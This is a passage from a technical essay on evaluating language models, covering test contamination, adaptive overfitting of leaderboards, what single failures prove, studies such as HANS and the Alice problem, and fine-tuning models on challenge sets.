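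Someone who knew c and m could solve the equation for p. An outsider usually knows only S, and many combinations of c, m and p give the same 67%. The model might have seen half of the items in training and gained modestly from them (m = 0.74), or it might have seen none and have a true accuracy of 67%.

The share c is hard to determine when the training data are private or contain semantic duplicates. It also doesn't distinguish between an item that appeared in training once, in a forum post, and one that appeared hundreds of times in a fine-tuning set.

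Finding m is harder still, because it requires knowing which items the model met, and accuracy on those items reflects both memory and skill. Separating the two would require a second model trained on the same data without the test items, which developers rarely build. A common substitute is to compare exposed with unexposed items, but items copied around the web may be easier or more famous than the rest. Exposure could also push m below p where the web mostly repeats a wrong answer, as with some of the car-wash material. And c can be large while m is barely higher than p, which seems to have happened with GPT-3 and the Winograd schemas.

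For a small handwritten set, the mixture often reduces to one of its two terms. The 2020 GPT-3 prompts were all on one web page, so a model trained on that page was trained on all of them. In that case c is 1, and the score equals m regardless of p.

### Overfitting through scores alone

A test set can also lose its value even if none of its items enter the training data. Developers keep the changes that raise the score and drop the rest. After enough rounds, they have fitted their model to chance features of that set, which is called overfitting.

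The damage depends on whether the scores influence what comes next. If somebody fixes k models in advance and scores each on the same n randomly drawn items, then for any margin ε

probability that some score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n).

The error then grows only as √(log k / n), where k is the number of models and n is the number of items. With 1,000 items and 95% confidence, the error is at most 4.3 percentage points for one model, 7.3 for a thousand and 9.4 for a million.

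The bound no longer applies once people choose each new model in the light of earlier scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack on the leaderboard of a prediction contest whose correct answers are all 0 or 1:

1. The attacker submits k lists of random guesses.
2. By luck, some of them score slightly above 50%. The attacker keeps those.
3. For each item, the attacker takes the majority vote of the lists that remain.

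Each of these lists matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final list's leaderboard accuracy exceeds 50% by an amount that grows as √(k/n), although the attacker knows nothing about the subject and has never seen an answer. In a simulation with 4,000 leaderboard items and 8,000 others, the final list scored far above chance on the leaderboard but only about 50% on the other items.

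Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies √(log k) by 1.4 and √k by 10. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives the same relation in terms of data. With ordinary averages, the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of questions if the analyst chooses them adaptively, but only with the logarithm of that number if the analyst fixes them beforehand.

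An analyst can get misleading results without intending to. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst following a common routine on pure noise. The data had 10,000 random variables and random labels, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst picked variables that correlated with the label in the training data, used 10,000 held-out items to confirm each correlation, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. The classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on those same held-out items, but it was right only half the time on fresh data.

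Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. This keeps participants from seeing small lucky gains and accumulating them. The error of the best published score grows no faster than about (log k / n)^(1/3), and they prove that no method can do better than √(log k / n). Dwork and colleagues' version for held-out data is similar. It mostly confirms that training and held-out results agree, and when they don't, it gives the held-out result with random noise added.

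These growth rates describe the worst case, and overfitting in practice can be much milder. When Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a real contest on predicting photo quality, they found little overfitting. One possible reason is that people who only check whether a new model clearly beats their old one are already roughly following the Ladder. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* offers another possible reason. It proves that similarity between models limits overfitting, because a thousand near-copies have far fewer chances of a lucky score than a thousand independent models.

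Picking the best of several model versions inflates the score much more on a small prompt set than on a large one. If a developer tests 20 versions on the same 80 prompts, and each has a true success rate of 50% with independent errors, the highest score will average about 60%. With 10,000 prompts, it would average about 51%.

### What a single failure can prove

One valid failure disproves the claim that a model always answers a certain kind of question correctly, however long someone searched for that failure. It doesn't matter that the question was selected because the model failed it, since the claim allows no exceptions. The failure is valid only if the reference answer is right, the question is of the kind the claim covers, and the tester reported the prompt and output accurately. One valid failure may be all a buyer needs to know about when the software must never make a certain mistake.

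If a model is 99% reliable, someone who tries 300 independent prompts has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. A single published failure is therefore no evidence against a claim of 99% reliability unless the tester also reports how many prompts passed.

Old failures are also useful to retest after each update, ideally together with old successes, because, as Davis and Marcus note, nothing in machine learning guarantees that a problem one version solves will stay solved in the next.

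A deliberate search for failures can yield a meaningful rate if the tester records every attempt. In *Beat the AI*, crowdworkers wrote a question that defeated the model in 59.4% of attempts against BiDAF, 47.1% against BERT and 44.0% against RoBERTa. The models that scored higher on ordinary questions at the time were defeated less often. These rates measure how easily a motivated person can break each model, not how often it fails in everyday use.

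## Experiments on whether failures persist across runs, wordings and models

A screenshot of a failure records one model's answer to one wording of one question. Researchers have tested whether such failures recur by retraining the same model many times, rewording the same question and putting the same questions to many models.

### A hundred copies of one model

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models with good scores on MNLI, a benchmark that tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, were using a shortcut. The models would answer that the second sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first. This gives the right answer when the first sentence is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the second is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one when the first is "The actor was paid by the judge", which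 has the same words but doesn't imply the second. Training on MNLI could easily have taught models this shortcut, because 2,158 of its training examples support it and only 261 contradict it.

The HANS challenge set contains 1,000 sentence pairs from each of 30 templates. The shortcut, or a narrower version of it, gives the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the rest. BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI, got nearly everything right in the first half and did much worse than guessing in the second. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", it scored 0%. Three linguists who did not know HANS averaged 97% on a sample. Crowdworkers averaged 76% and did about equally well on both halves, so the shortcut probably didn't cause their mistakes.

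HANS has 1,000 pairs per template, and for this copy of BERT, failure on one subject-object swap predicted failure on the other 999. A single corner case could not have shown this. McCoy and colleagues still did not conclude that BERT was unable to tell subjects from objects, because earlier work had found that it could make verbs agree with their subjects, which requires that distinction. They attributed the failures mostly to training data that didn't make clear how the distinction bears on inference, and adding HANS-like examples did raise the scores.

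The 0% came from a single training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. All the copies started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same examples. Only the order of the examples and the random starting values of the final layer differed. These are the shares of right answers, with the HANS rows limited to pairs on which the shortcut fails:

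| Test | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI questions | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS: subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| HANS: extra phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| HANS: passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The 100 copies of BERT had nearly identical MNLI scores, but one copy got every subject-object swap wrong and another got two thirds right. Whether "BERT fails on swaps" therefore depends partly on which copy was tested. Even the best copies hadn't mastered the swaps, since guessing gives 50%. No copy got more than 4% of the passive sentences right, and at least four other templates were about as hard for all 100. On these templates, failure on one sentence did predict failure on the template's other sentences and in the other training runs.

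All 100 copies also failed the same 526 of the 9,815 MNLI questions, and some of these questions probably have wrong reference answers. In one, the second sentence attributes a figure to a report that the first sentence never mentions, but the reference answer is that the second follows from the first. Consistent failure on a question is therefore not always evidence that the model lacks an ability.

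*BERTs of a feather* attributes the spread to the many equally good places where training can stop. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same copies, which found that they fall into two groups, one that uses sentence structure and one that treats a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words. The two groups sit in separate regions of low training error, so chance early in training may decide which strategy a copy learns.

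These were small classifiers, and nobody has published a comparable experiment with 100 copies of a modern chat model. Developers usually release only one copy, so if it fails a corner case and its successor passes, outsiders can't tell how much of the change is due to a better method and how much to a luckier training run.

### One problem with different numbers

Outsiders can at least change the question. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem called "Alice in Wonderland". Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) includes a typical wrong answer to a version in which Alice has four sisters and one brother. The response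 states that Alice's sisters are also her brother's sisters, but it leaves out Alice, gives the answer as four, and adds that the logic has been double-checked.

Nezhurina and colleagues made four versions of a problem that differ only in the numbers, none above seven, and ran each at least 30 times per model and prompt style. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. The gap remained whether they told it to think carefully or to give only the final number. Averaged over the versions, GPT-4o got 59% right, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models scored below 40%, and several never gave a right answer.

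Repeated runs alone would not have revealed this. A tester who picked the version of the problem that GPT-4 does badly on could run it 60 times, see almost no right answers, and reasonably conclude that GPT-4 can't solve such problems. Another tester with different numbers would conclude the opposite. Both testers would have reached the same verdict on the models that never succeeded.

To find out what was going wrong, they kept the family and changed only the question:

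- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? (N)
- How many siblings does Alice have? (N + M)
- How many girls are there in total? (M + 1)

Models that had scored close to zero on the original problem did well on all three controls, and the large swings in their scores between versions mostly disappeared. So the models could read the numbers, add them, work with family relations and tell that Alice is a girl. The last control has the same answer as the original, but the original also requires the model to take the brother's position and count Alice among his sisters.

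That is good evidence against the broad claim that these models can't do arithmetic or understand families. It doesn't explain why small changes in the numbers matter so much. Nezhurina and colleagues attribute this to the models failing to recognize the same structure from one version to the next, which is plausible but comes close to restating the result. It is hard to tell from four versions which feature of the numbers is responsible, and they name the lack of variety as a key limitation.

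Nezhurina and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The original problem had been public since May 2024, so they used newer versions, including one about friends instead of siblings. DeepSeek-R1 got 59% right on that version and o1-mini 53%, and the accuracy of both varied widely when the numbers in the problem changed. A distilled model based on Qwen, trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, got 0.3%, although it scored 94% on MATH-500, a set of much harder mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini did best, averaging above 70% over three of the newer problems. Their accuracy varied only weakly with the numbers, though the paper's introduction lists o3-mini among the models with strong variation. The researchers can't rule out that these two had trained on similar problems. This was a concern because Claude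 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the original problem, solved it reliably but did poorly on a similar problem that was not yet public.

*OpenThoughts* (2025), a paper on training data for reasoning models, reran the friends version and got the same overall result. Mid-sized reasoning models clearly beat the largest conventional models, but their scores still swung from version to version. Neither study includes a model from 2026.

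*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) takes the Alice failures as a sign of an architectural limit that keeps the models from reliably reassigning Alice from one family role to another. But several of the reasoning models are conventional models with further training, some of it on a small number of worked solutions to unrelated problems. That training changed the weights but not the architecture, and scores rose considerably. An architectural limit might still explain the remaining swings, but it can't fully explain the original collapse.

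Text around the question can matter as much as the question's own wording. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up to Jo's car-wash experiments, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same question with different instructions. With only Jo's situation-task-action-result scheme, the model chose to drive, the correct answer, in 20 of 20 runs, and then in 100 of 100. When the scheme was part of a longer prompt typical of products, the model passed 6 of 20 runs with one such prompt and none with another. A slight hint, such as emphasis on "my car", can also help. In Li and colleagues' set of 500 questions about hidden conditions, the models got 59% of the questions without a hint right in all ten runs, and 75% of those with a slight one.

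### Which questions stay hard

Failures also differ from model to model. Wu and colleagues sorted their impossible tasks by the kind of impossibility. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed and refused 63% of the tasks that break a rule, such as paying with a photograph of banknotes, but only 30% of those in which a tool lacks a necessary property, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. GPT-5.5 did so for 46% and 53%, respectively. A tester with a few tasks of the first kind would therefore disagree with a tester with a few of the second kind about which model has more common sense.

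Sung, Gor and colleagues, in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, ask whether questions written to defeat models are still harder for models than for people. They used 9,347 human responses and the answers of ten models, the oldest from 2020 and the newest from 2024. Their method comes from educational testing and is called item response theory. It estimates a skill β for each person or model, and a difficulty θ and a discrimination γ for each question, so that

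probability of a right answer = σ(γ(β − θ)),

where σ converts any number into a probability. A raw pass rate can't distinguish a hard question from an ambiguous one. In this method, an ambiguous question tends to have a γ near zero, because skill barely helps.

For each question they take the probability that a skilled person answers correctly and subtract the probability for a skilled model, where "skilled" means above the average of one's own group. This margin is μ. Their score is

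AdvScore = μ ÷ (1 + δ) × (1 + κ),

where δ measures disagreement among the best human players and lowers the score, and κ rewards questions that separate strong from weak players. A positive score means that people still have the advantage.

Two of the four collections they examined have had negative scores since 2022. Models led people by 12 percentage points on Bamboogle, which asks two-step questions such as the capital of the second-largest US state, and by 5 on FM2, a fact-checking set. TrickMe was the hardest for models in 2020 but then lost most of its lead, and people finished 9 points ahead on it. People had their largest margin, 17 points, on the team's own AdvQA, whose 182 questions come from trivia writers working against live models. One asks which compass direction doesn't appear in the name of any US state. People answered "east", while two of the three model answers shown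 were "south" and "west".

The comparison is not entirely even, because teams of trivia experts answered AdvQA alongside crowdworkers, while only crowdworkers answered Bamboogle. That could account for some of the difference in margins. The decline of the older sets is more convincing, but Sung and colleagues note that models may have become better at fact-checking or may have trained on similar questions, and AdvScore does not distinguish between these explanations.

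### Humanity's First Exam

The best evidence on current models is Kelly and colleagues' benchmark, which directly tests whether failing one easy question predicts failing others like it. They wrote new questions and kept those that at least one of five models failed at least once in four tries. They wrote variants of each question by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing the layout of a picture, and kept the variants that at least one model also failed. One question shows a picture and asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them.

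Four people tried each original question without a calculator or other tools. Kelly and colleagues kept a family, meaning an original question and its variants, only if at least three of the four people answered the original correctly. An audit then removed 115 of the remaining 251 families for ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers, faulty variants or trouble with the automatic grader. The final set has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and 58% of the questions include an image.

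They ran 18 models six times on every question. From these runs they estimated how often a model would be right on a single try, at least once in 16 tries on a family (four per question), and on all 16:

| Model | Single try | At least once in 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
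| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The best five models score 96% to 98% on a single try and average 86% when they have to be right on every try. Of the 18 models, 16 came out after the questions were written, so their high scores can't come from regression to the mean in the models used to select the questions.

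If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly over all tries, a model with its 97.8% accuracy would get 16 right answers in a row only about 70% of the time. It does much better than that because its errors fall on a few questions it gets wrong nearly every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score comes from questions a model failed in all six runs, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

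A model that repeatedly fails one question usually passes the others in its family. If its failures on the four questions were unrelated, Gemini 4 Carbon would pass all 16 tries on 77.4% of families, compared with the 80.5% it actually passed. The difference is between 2 and 8 percentage points for the top 12 models, so failing one question only weakly predicts failing its variants. In most families where one of these models failed at all, its failures were all on the same question.

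Different models also tend to fail on the same question. In one family of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. It accounted for 78 failed runs, and the other three combined accounted for 11. Kelly and colleagues had checked the family by hand and found nothing wrong with it. Something specific to that question, rather than spatial reasoning in general, is hard for models from three companies.

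Mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the remaining wrong answers. Most are misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects, and many of the counts are off by only one. A language model assigned these causes, and a second one put the visual share at 72%. In another 8% of wrong answers, the tested model solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the one it was given, or accepted a false premise. Claude Opus 5.5 also refused to answer in 1.6% of its runs, which lowered its score on the strictest measure by 4.4 points.

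More reasoning before answering helps much more with text than with pictures. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score for all 16 tries fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions, but by only 3 on vision. A tester who used the low setting could easily have published a list of simple sums and puzzles that the model supposedly can't do.

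### Missing abilities or unreliable ones

Kelly and colleagues conclude that lack of ability is rarely why leading models fail these tasks, since the models solve almost every family at least once. That is a generous test of ability, because one success in 16 tries can be a lucky guess, especially if the question is whether an arrow points left or right. Solving one variant also doesn't explain why a model gets another wrong six times out of six.

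Still, their results and the Alice controls make it hard to treat a single failure as proof that a model lacks a broad ability such as counting or common sense. Narrower claims are better supported. For example, all 100 copies of BERT failed on passives in a test with 1,000 pairs. In current models, the best candidates for narrow gaps are specific weaknesses in vision, such as counting objects that partly hide one another, because these recur across models and extra reasoning does little to fix them. Establishing such a gap takes many related questions, as HANS had.

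Kelly and colleagues prefer to treat the unreliability itself as the finding. An automated process that calls a model thousands of times needs it to be right every time, so whether the model has the underlying ability hardly matters for that purpose. Li and colleagues found a similar gap on their 500 questions. Their 14 models answered 70% to 86% of the questions correctly in a single run, but only 50% to 75% correctly in all ten. When GLM-5.1 recognized that one of Wu and colleagues' tasks was impossible, it still went ahead 86% of the time.

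The size of the gap depends on how many successes in a row the tester requires, and 16 is only one possible choice. On Kelly and colleagues' measure, a single wrong answer in six runs of one question limits the score for its whole family to 33%. As with any set built from failures, the rates don't carry over to everyday use.

No human figure exists for comparison, because each person tried each original question once and nobody tried the variants. People got 90.8% of the final originals right, which is less than the best models got on a single try. If people's errors were independent, they would get 16 in a row right about 21% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, since someone who has understood a question will usually get it right again.

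## Experiments that fine-tune models on corner cases

The 100 copies of BERT that failed on passive sentences were all trained on the same examples, so either the examples or the model could be at fault. Researchers can check by training the model on some of the questions it gets wrong. If a few of these fix the problem, the fault was probably mostly in the original examples. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) made this a standard test, named after the small dose of the challenge set that the model receives.

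### The procedure and its three outcomes

The test uses an ordinary benchmark and a challenge set, each with some training examples and some held-out items.

1. Train the model on the ordinary examples and score it on both sets of held-out items. The difference between the two scores is the gap.
2. Continue the training on a few examples from the challenge set. Stop once the score on a separate batch of ordinary questions has gone five passes without improving.
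3. Score the model again on both sets of held-out items.

Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes of fine-tuning on a challenge set. If the gap between the ordinary and challenge scores closes and the ordinary score holds, they conclude that the original training data lacked variety. If neither score changes, they conclude that the model has a real weakness. If the ordinary score falls, they conclude that the challenge set follows a pattern that conflicts with the ordinary data.

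They applied the test to six challenge sets. Five are for models trained on the sentence pairs of MNLI, and the sixth, Adversarial SQuAD, tests reading comprehension. They used two models for each kind of task, all from before BERT, and the two behaved similarly. These are the results for one model of each kind:

| Challenge set | What it contains | Effect of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" after the second sentence | 100 examples close over 90% of the gap |
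| Negation | "and false is not true" after the second sentence | 100 examples close over 90% of the gap |
| Spelling errors | Misspelt words, such as "ordets" | Hardly any change |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times after the first sentence | Hardly any change |
| Numerical reasoning | Sentences with quantities | 100 examples close the gap, but the ordinary score falls substantially |
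| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence at the end of the passage | 400 examples close about 60% of the gap, but the ordinary score falls by 7% |

A hundred examples are less than 0.03% of MNLI's training data. A model that needs so few to cope with "and true is true" probably wasn't missing any deep ability to understand sentences. But even this result, the most favourable of the three outcomes, doesn't show that the model understands them. It could close the gap by learning to ignore that one phrase, which wouldn't change its ordinary score because ordinary questions don't contain the phrase.

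The two sets on which scores hardly changed are weaker evidence of a defect than they seem. On length mismatch, the model had scored only 2.5% lower than on ordinary questions before fine-tuning, so it had little room to improve. The spelling result is more informative, because a version of the model that also read words letter by letter did no better. But Liu and colleagues never used more than 1,000 challenge examples, and the model might still learn to handle misspellings if it were trained on 100,000.

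### Three rules instead of arithmetic

One pair in the numerical set begins with "Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags", and the second sentence changes the amount to "less than 750 pounds". The set's creators had concluded from a model's failures that it couldn't reason with numbers. But fine-tuning on 100 examples was enough to close the gap, and the model is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few.

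Liu and colleagues looked for something easier that it could have learned. The set has 7,596 pairs, divided equally between MNLI's three answers ("follows", "contradicts" and "neither"). Three rules, applied in this order, sort most of them without looking at a single number:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradicts". This gets 1,235 pairs right and none wrong.
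2. If the second sentence contains either phrase, answer "neither". This gets 2,532 right and 132 wrong.
3. Otherwise, answer "follows". This gets 2,466 right and 1,231 wrong.

That makes 6,233 correct answers, or 82%, compared with 33% for guessing. The second rule alone identifies every pair whose right answer is "neither". The rules could also explain why the ordinary score fell, because "more than" also occurs in ordinary MNLI questions, where it doesn't determine the answer. Liu and colleagues showed that rules of this kind would be enough, but not that their models had learned these particular rules.

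Adversarial SQuAD has a similar flaw. The misleading sentence always comes last, so a model can avoid it by ignoring the end of every passage, which lowers its score on ordinary passages where the answer is at the end.

Checking a challenge set against simple rules is worth the small effort it takes. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models count how often a letter occurs in a word. The letter asked about was enough to predict the count for 46% of the items, and the number of repeated letters in the word predicted it for 59%. The researchers rebuilt the test until neither clue predicted the count better than always giving the most common answer.

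### Training on HANS-like examples

McCoy and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment with HANS, the challenge set of sentence pairs that use the same words but often differ in meaning. They added 30,000 new examples, built from HANS's 30 templates, to the MNLI training data. BERT then got nearly all of HANS right, and its MNLI score stayed at 84%.

Another of their models has a real weakness. It ignores word order, so "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge" are the same input to it. After the same training, it got only 26% right on the group of pairs that includes such swaps. The researchers knew of this defect from the model's design and didn't have to infer it from the failure of training to fix it.

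BERT's perfect score came from new sentences in familiar templates. To find out whether it had learned more than the templates, McCoy and colleagues withheld six of the 30 at a time and tested BERT on those. Some of the results were:

| Withheld template | MNLI only | MNLI and other HANS templates |
|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" does not imply "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0% | 100% |
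| "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" does not imply "The banker called the tourists" | 18% | 84% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 0% |
| "The authors were supported by the tourists" implies "The tourists supported the authors" | 100% | 0% |
| "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" implies "The banker ran" | 100% | 3% |

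BERT learned something general about swaps. In the last two rows, however, the extra training made it get examples wrong that it had previously gotten right. McCoy and colleagues suggest this happened because they withheld the passives that do imply the second sentence, so BERT saw only passives that don't and learned that a passive never does. A model that answers "drive" to every question about a car wash would be making the same mistake.

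The HANS paper also reports results on another team's challenge set, which uses comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". On pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first, BERT's score rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, like most of those in HANS, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### Patterns that differ from the training examples

In *Diversify Your Datasets* (2019), Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues changed one property of the examples at a time. Their numerical test requires the model to compare two numbers. For example, if a marriage lasted more than 7 years, it also lasted more than 2 and didn't last less than 5. BERT, trained on MNLI, got 40% right. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples with numbers between 2 and 999, it seemed to have mastered the task. After 100,000 it was nearly perfect, though its MNLI score fell by as much as 6.5%.

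They then fine-tuned BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49. It did well on new sentences with numbers in that range, but on numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299 it stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples. Rozen and colleagues suspect that it had mostly memorized which number in a pair is larger. Each sentence has one of 20 numbers, with "more than", "less than" or nothing before it, so a pair of sentences allows at most 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations. Memorization is easily possible because 20,000 training examples could cover all of these several times.

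They conclude that the model has an inherent weakness, but that conclusion may be too strong. The range from 2 to 999 contains about a million pairs of numbers. If the 100,000 examples were spread across that range, they covered at most a tenth of the pairs, and BERT can't have memorized the rest. It may have learned the order of the numbers it had seen, which is more than memorizing pairs but less than understanding numbers in general.

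Their second test produced a different kind of mixed result. It measures whether the model treats "lend Italy some land" as equivalent to "lend some land to Italy", but not to "lend Italy" alone. Fine-tuning raised BERT's score on the contradictory pairs from almost nothing to about 90%. The gain carried over to verbs that weren't in the fine-tuning data, but it carried over less well from short, simple sentences to long, nested ones. How well fine-tuning generalizes therefore depends on which property the tester changes, so a single transfer test can overstate or understate it.

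### The same tests on large language models

The closest modern equivalent is *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026), in which a model receives a claim and some evidence and must decide whether the claim is true. Aarnes and Setty altered the numbers in true claims in six ways, for example by turning an unemployment rate of 3.5% into "six percent". Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open-weight model, recognized 63% of the resulting false claims. Fine-tuning it only on unaltered claims lowered this to 9%, while adding all six kinds of altered claim to the training data raised it to 98%.

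Training on a single kind of alteration did not have this effect. Every model trained this way scored at least 96% on that kind, but its score collapsed on at least one other. A model trained on claims in which Aarnes and Setty had replaced the numbers with "#" symbols got all claims of that kind right, but only 18% of those in which they had changed digits to words or words to digits.

Fine-tuning can also teach a convention, as with the "#" claims. Aarnes and Setty label a claim with a hidden number as false, though many people would call it impossible to check. GPT-5.4 Pro's labels matched theirs on only 17% of these claims. Without this category, its average would rise from 74% to a little under 90%, and the small model's lead would shrink.

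The researchers checked whether the fine-tuned model was only detecting signs of editing, in which case the gain should be largest for the most conspicuous alterations. Instead, the gain was about 8 percentage points for numbers within 25% of the original and about 3 points for numbers that were off by more than 100%. This is good evidence that the model compared the two numbers in some way.

Aarnes and Setty also used a dataset in which the claim stays the same and the number in the evidence changes. The untuned model got 91% right, but the model trained on altered claims got 78%. It accepted "$24.9 million" as support for the claim that a film had grossed more than $25 million. It had learned to check whether two numbers are roughly equal, which was enough for the training examples but fails when a claim sets a limit. Training on both datasets raised the score to 98% on each, so the model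 was able to learn both tasks, but the first training set had not required it to check limits.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, repeated the idea behind Adversarial SQuAD with arithmetic problems that contain irrelevant facts. They trained a small Llama model on problems of up to 15 steps and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right. These are its scores:

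| Training problems | Up to 15 steps, with irrelevant facts | 16 to 22 steps, with irrelevant facts | 16 to 22 steps, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| No irrelevant facts | 36% | 13% | 17% |
| Few irrelevant facts | 65% | 7% | 7% |
| Many irrelevant facts | 78% | 19% | 20% |

The score rises from 36% to 78% on the shorter problems but only from 13% to 19% on the longer ones, which the last column shows were hard even without irrelevant facts. After training with many such facts, the model was hardly distracted by them at either length. It had learned to ignore them but not to solve longer problems. A tester who saw only the middle column might wrongly conclude that the ability to ignore irrelevant facts hadn't carried over to longer problems. Training with few irrelevant facts more than halved the score on longer problems that had none.

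Counting letters gives a less tidy picture. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to count one letter, using 7,790 words, and tested it on 7,790 others. These are the shares of wrong answers:

| Model | Counting "r" | Counting "a" | Counting "m" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.3% | 13.0% | 11.8% |
| Fine-tuned on "r" | 0.7% | 12.6% | 1.6% |
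| Fine-tuned on "a" | 8.4% | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Fine-tuned on "m" | 5.3% | 13.0% | 0.6% |

Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learns how many r's each token contains. That can't be the whole explanation, because such a list wouldn't help with "m". But a general skill of counting letters should also have helped with "a". The model evidently learned something in between, and the experiment doesn't show what.

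### Telling a repaired item, a trick and a skill apart

A model with a repaired item gives the right answer to the question it trained on and may fail on any variant. A model with a learned trick also answers unseen items from the same challenge set, using a rule that works only there. A model with the skill still succeeds when that rule gives the wrong answer. Held-out items from the challenge set can rule out the first of these explanations but not the second, which is why the original inoculation test needs a further step. The tester has to work out which simple rules would succeed on the set and then write items on which they fail:

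| | Question it trained on | Unseen items from the same set | Items on which the simple rules fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired item | Right | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong |
| Learned trick | Right | Right | Mostly wrong |
| Skill | Right | Right | Right |

Some models may have been fixed on the strawberry question without becoming reliable at counting letters in general. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) includes conversations from November 2025 in which leading models correctly counted the r's in "strawberry" but made mistakes on slight variations of the question. An extra r in "strawberry" and a confusing parenthesis misled Gemini. These are a few hand-picked conversations, so they don't show how often this happens.

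If the model passes the harder items, it may have learned the skill from the new examples or had it all along. A model can have a latent skill and a gap in its training data at the same time, and McCoy and colleagues had suspected both in BERT. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT could already represent sentence structure. If so, they reasoned, a few examples of one construction should improve its answers on others. Otherwise, it would need examples of each construction.

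"Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics" (Min et al., 2020) added examples to BERT's training data by swapping subject and object in ordinary MNLI sentences, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". With 405 such examples, BERT got all the subject-object swaps in the HANS test set right. With 1,215, its score also rose from 41% to 89% on sentences such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", which the new examples didn't target. Sentences with their words in random order brought no improvement, so the gain depended on the structure of the examples. These results are good evidence that BERT already had a latent skill at using syntax.

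Passives were the exception. Training on the swapped sentences raised BERT's score on them only to 13%, and training on 1,215 examples made from passives left it at 1%. McCoy and colleagues had reached 100% by training on roughly 2,000 passives in HANS's own format. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that their BERT had learned HANS's passive templates rather than the passive construction in general.

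Experiments also need a comparison model that receives only ordinary training, because some failures can be reduced without corner cases. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that BERT does significantly better on HANS when it is fine-tuned for more than ten passes instead of the usual three. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026), altered prompts initially reduced programming models' performance by 78% on average. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the loss to 13%, and fine-tuning that included altered prompts cut it to 8%. Without the ordinary group for comparison, researchers would have attributed the whole improvement to training on altered prompts.

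Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model learned from its fine-tuning examples. They record the model's loss on each answer just before it trains on that answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so it is high when that answer was unexpected. Then they compute

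EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L,

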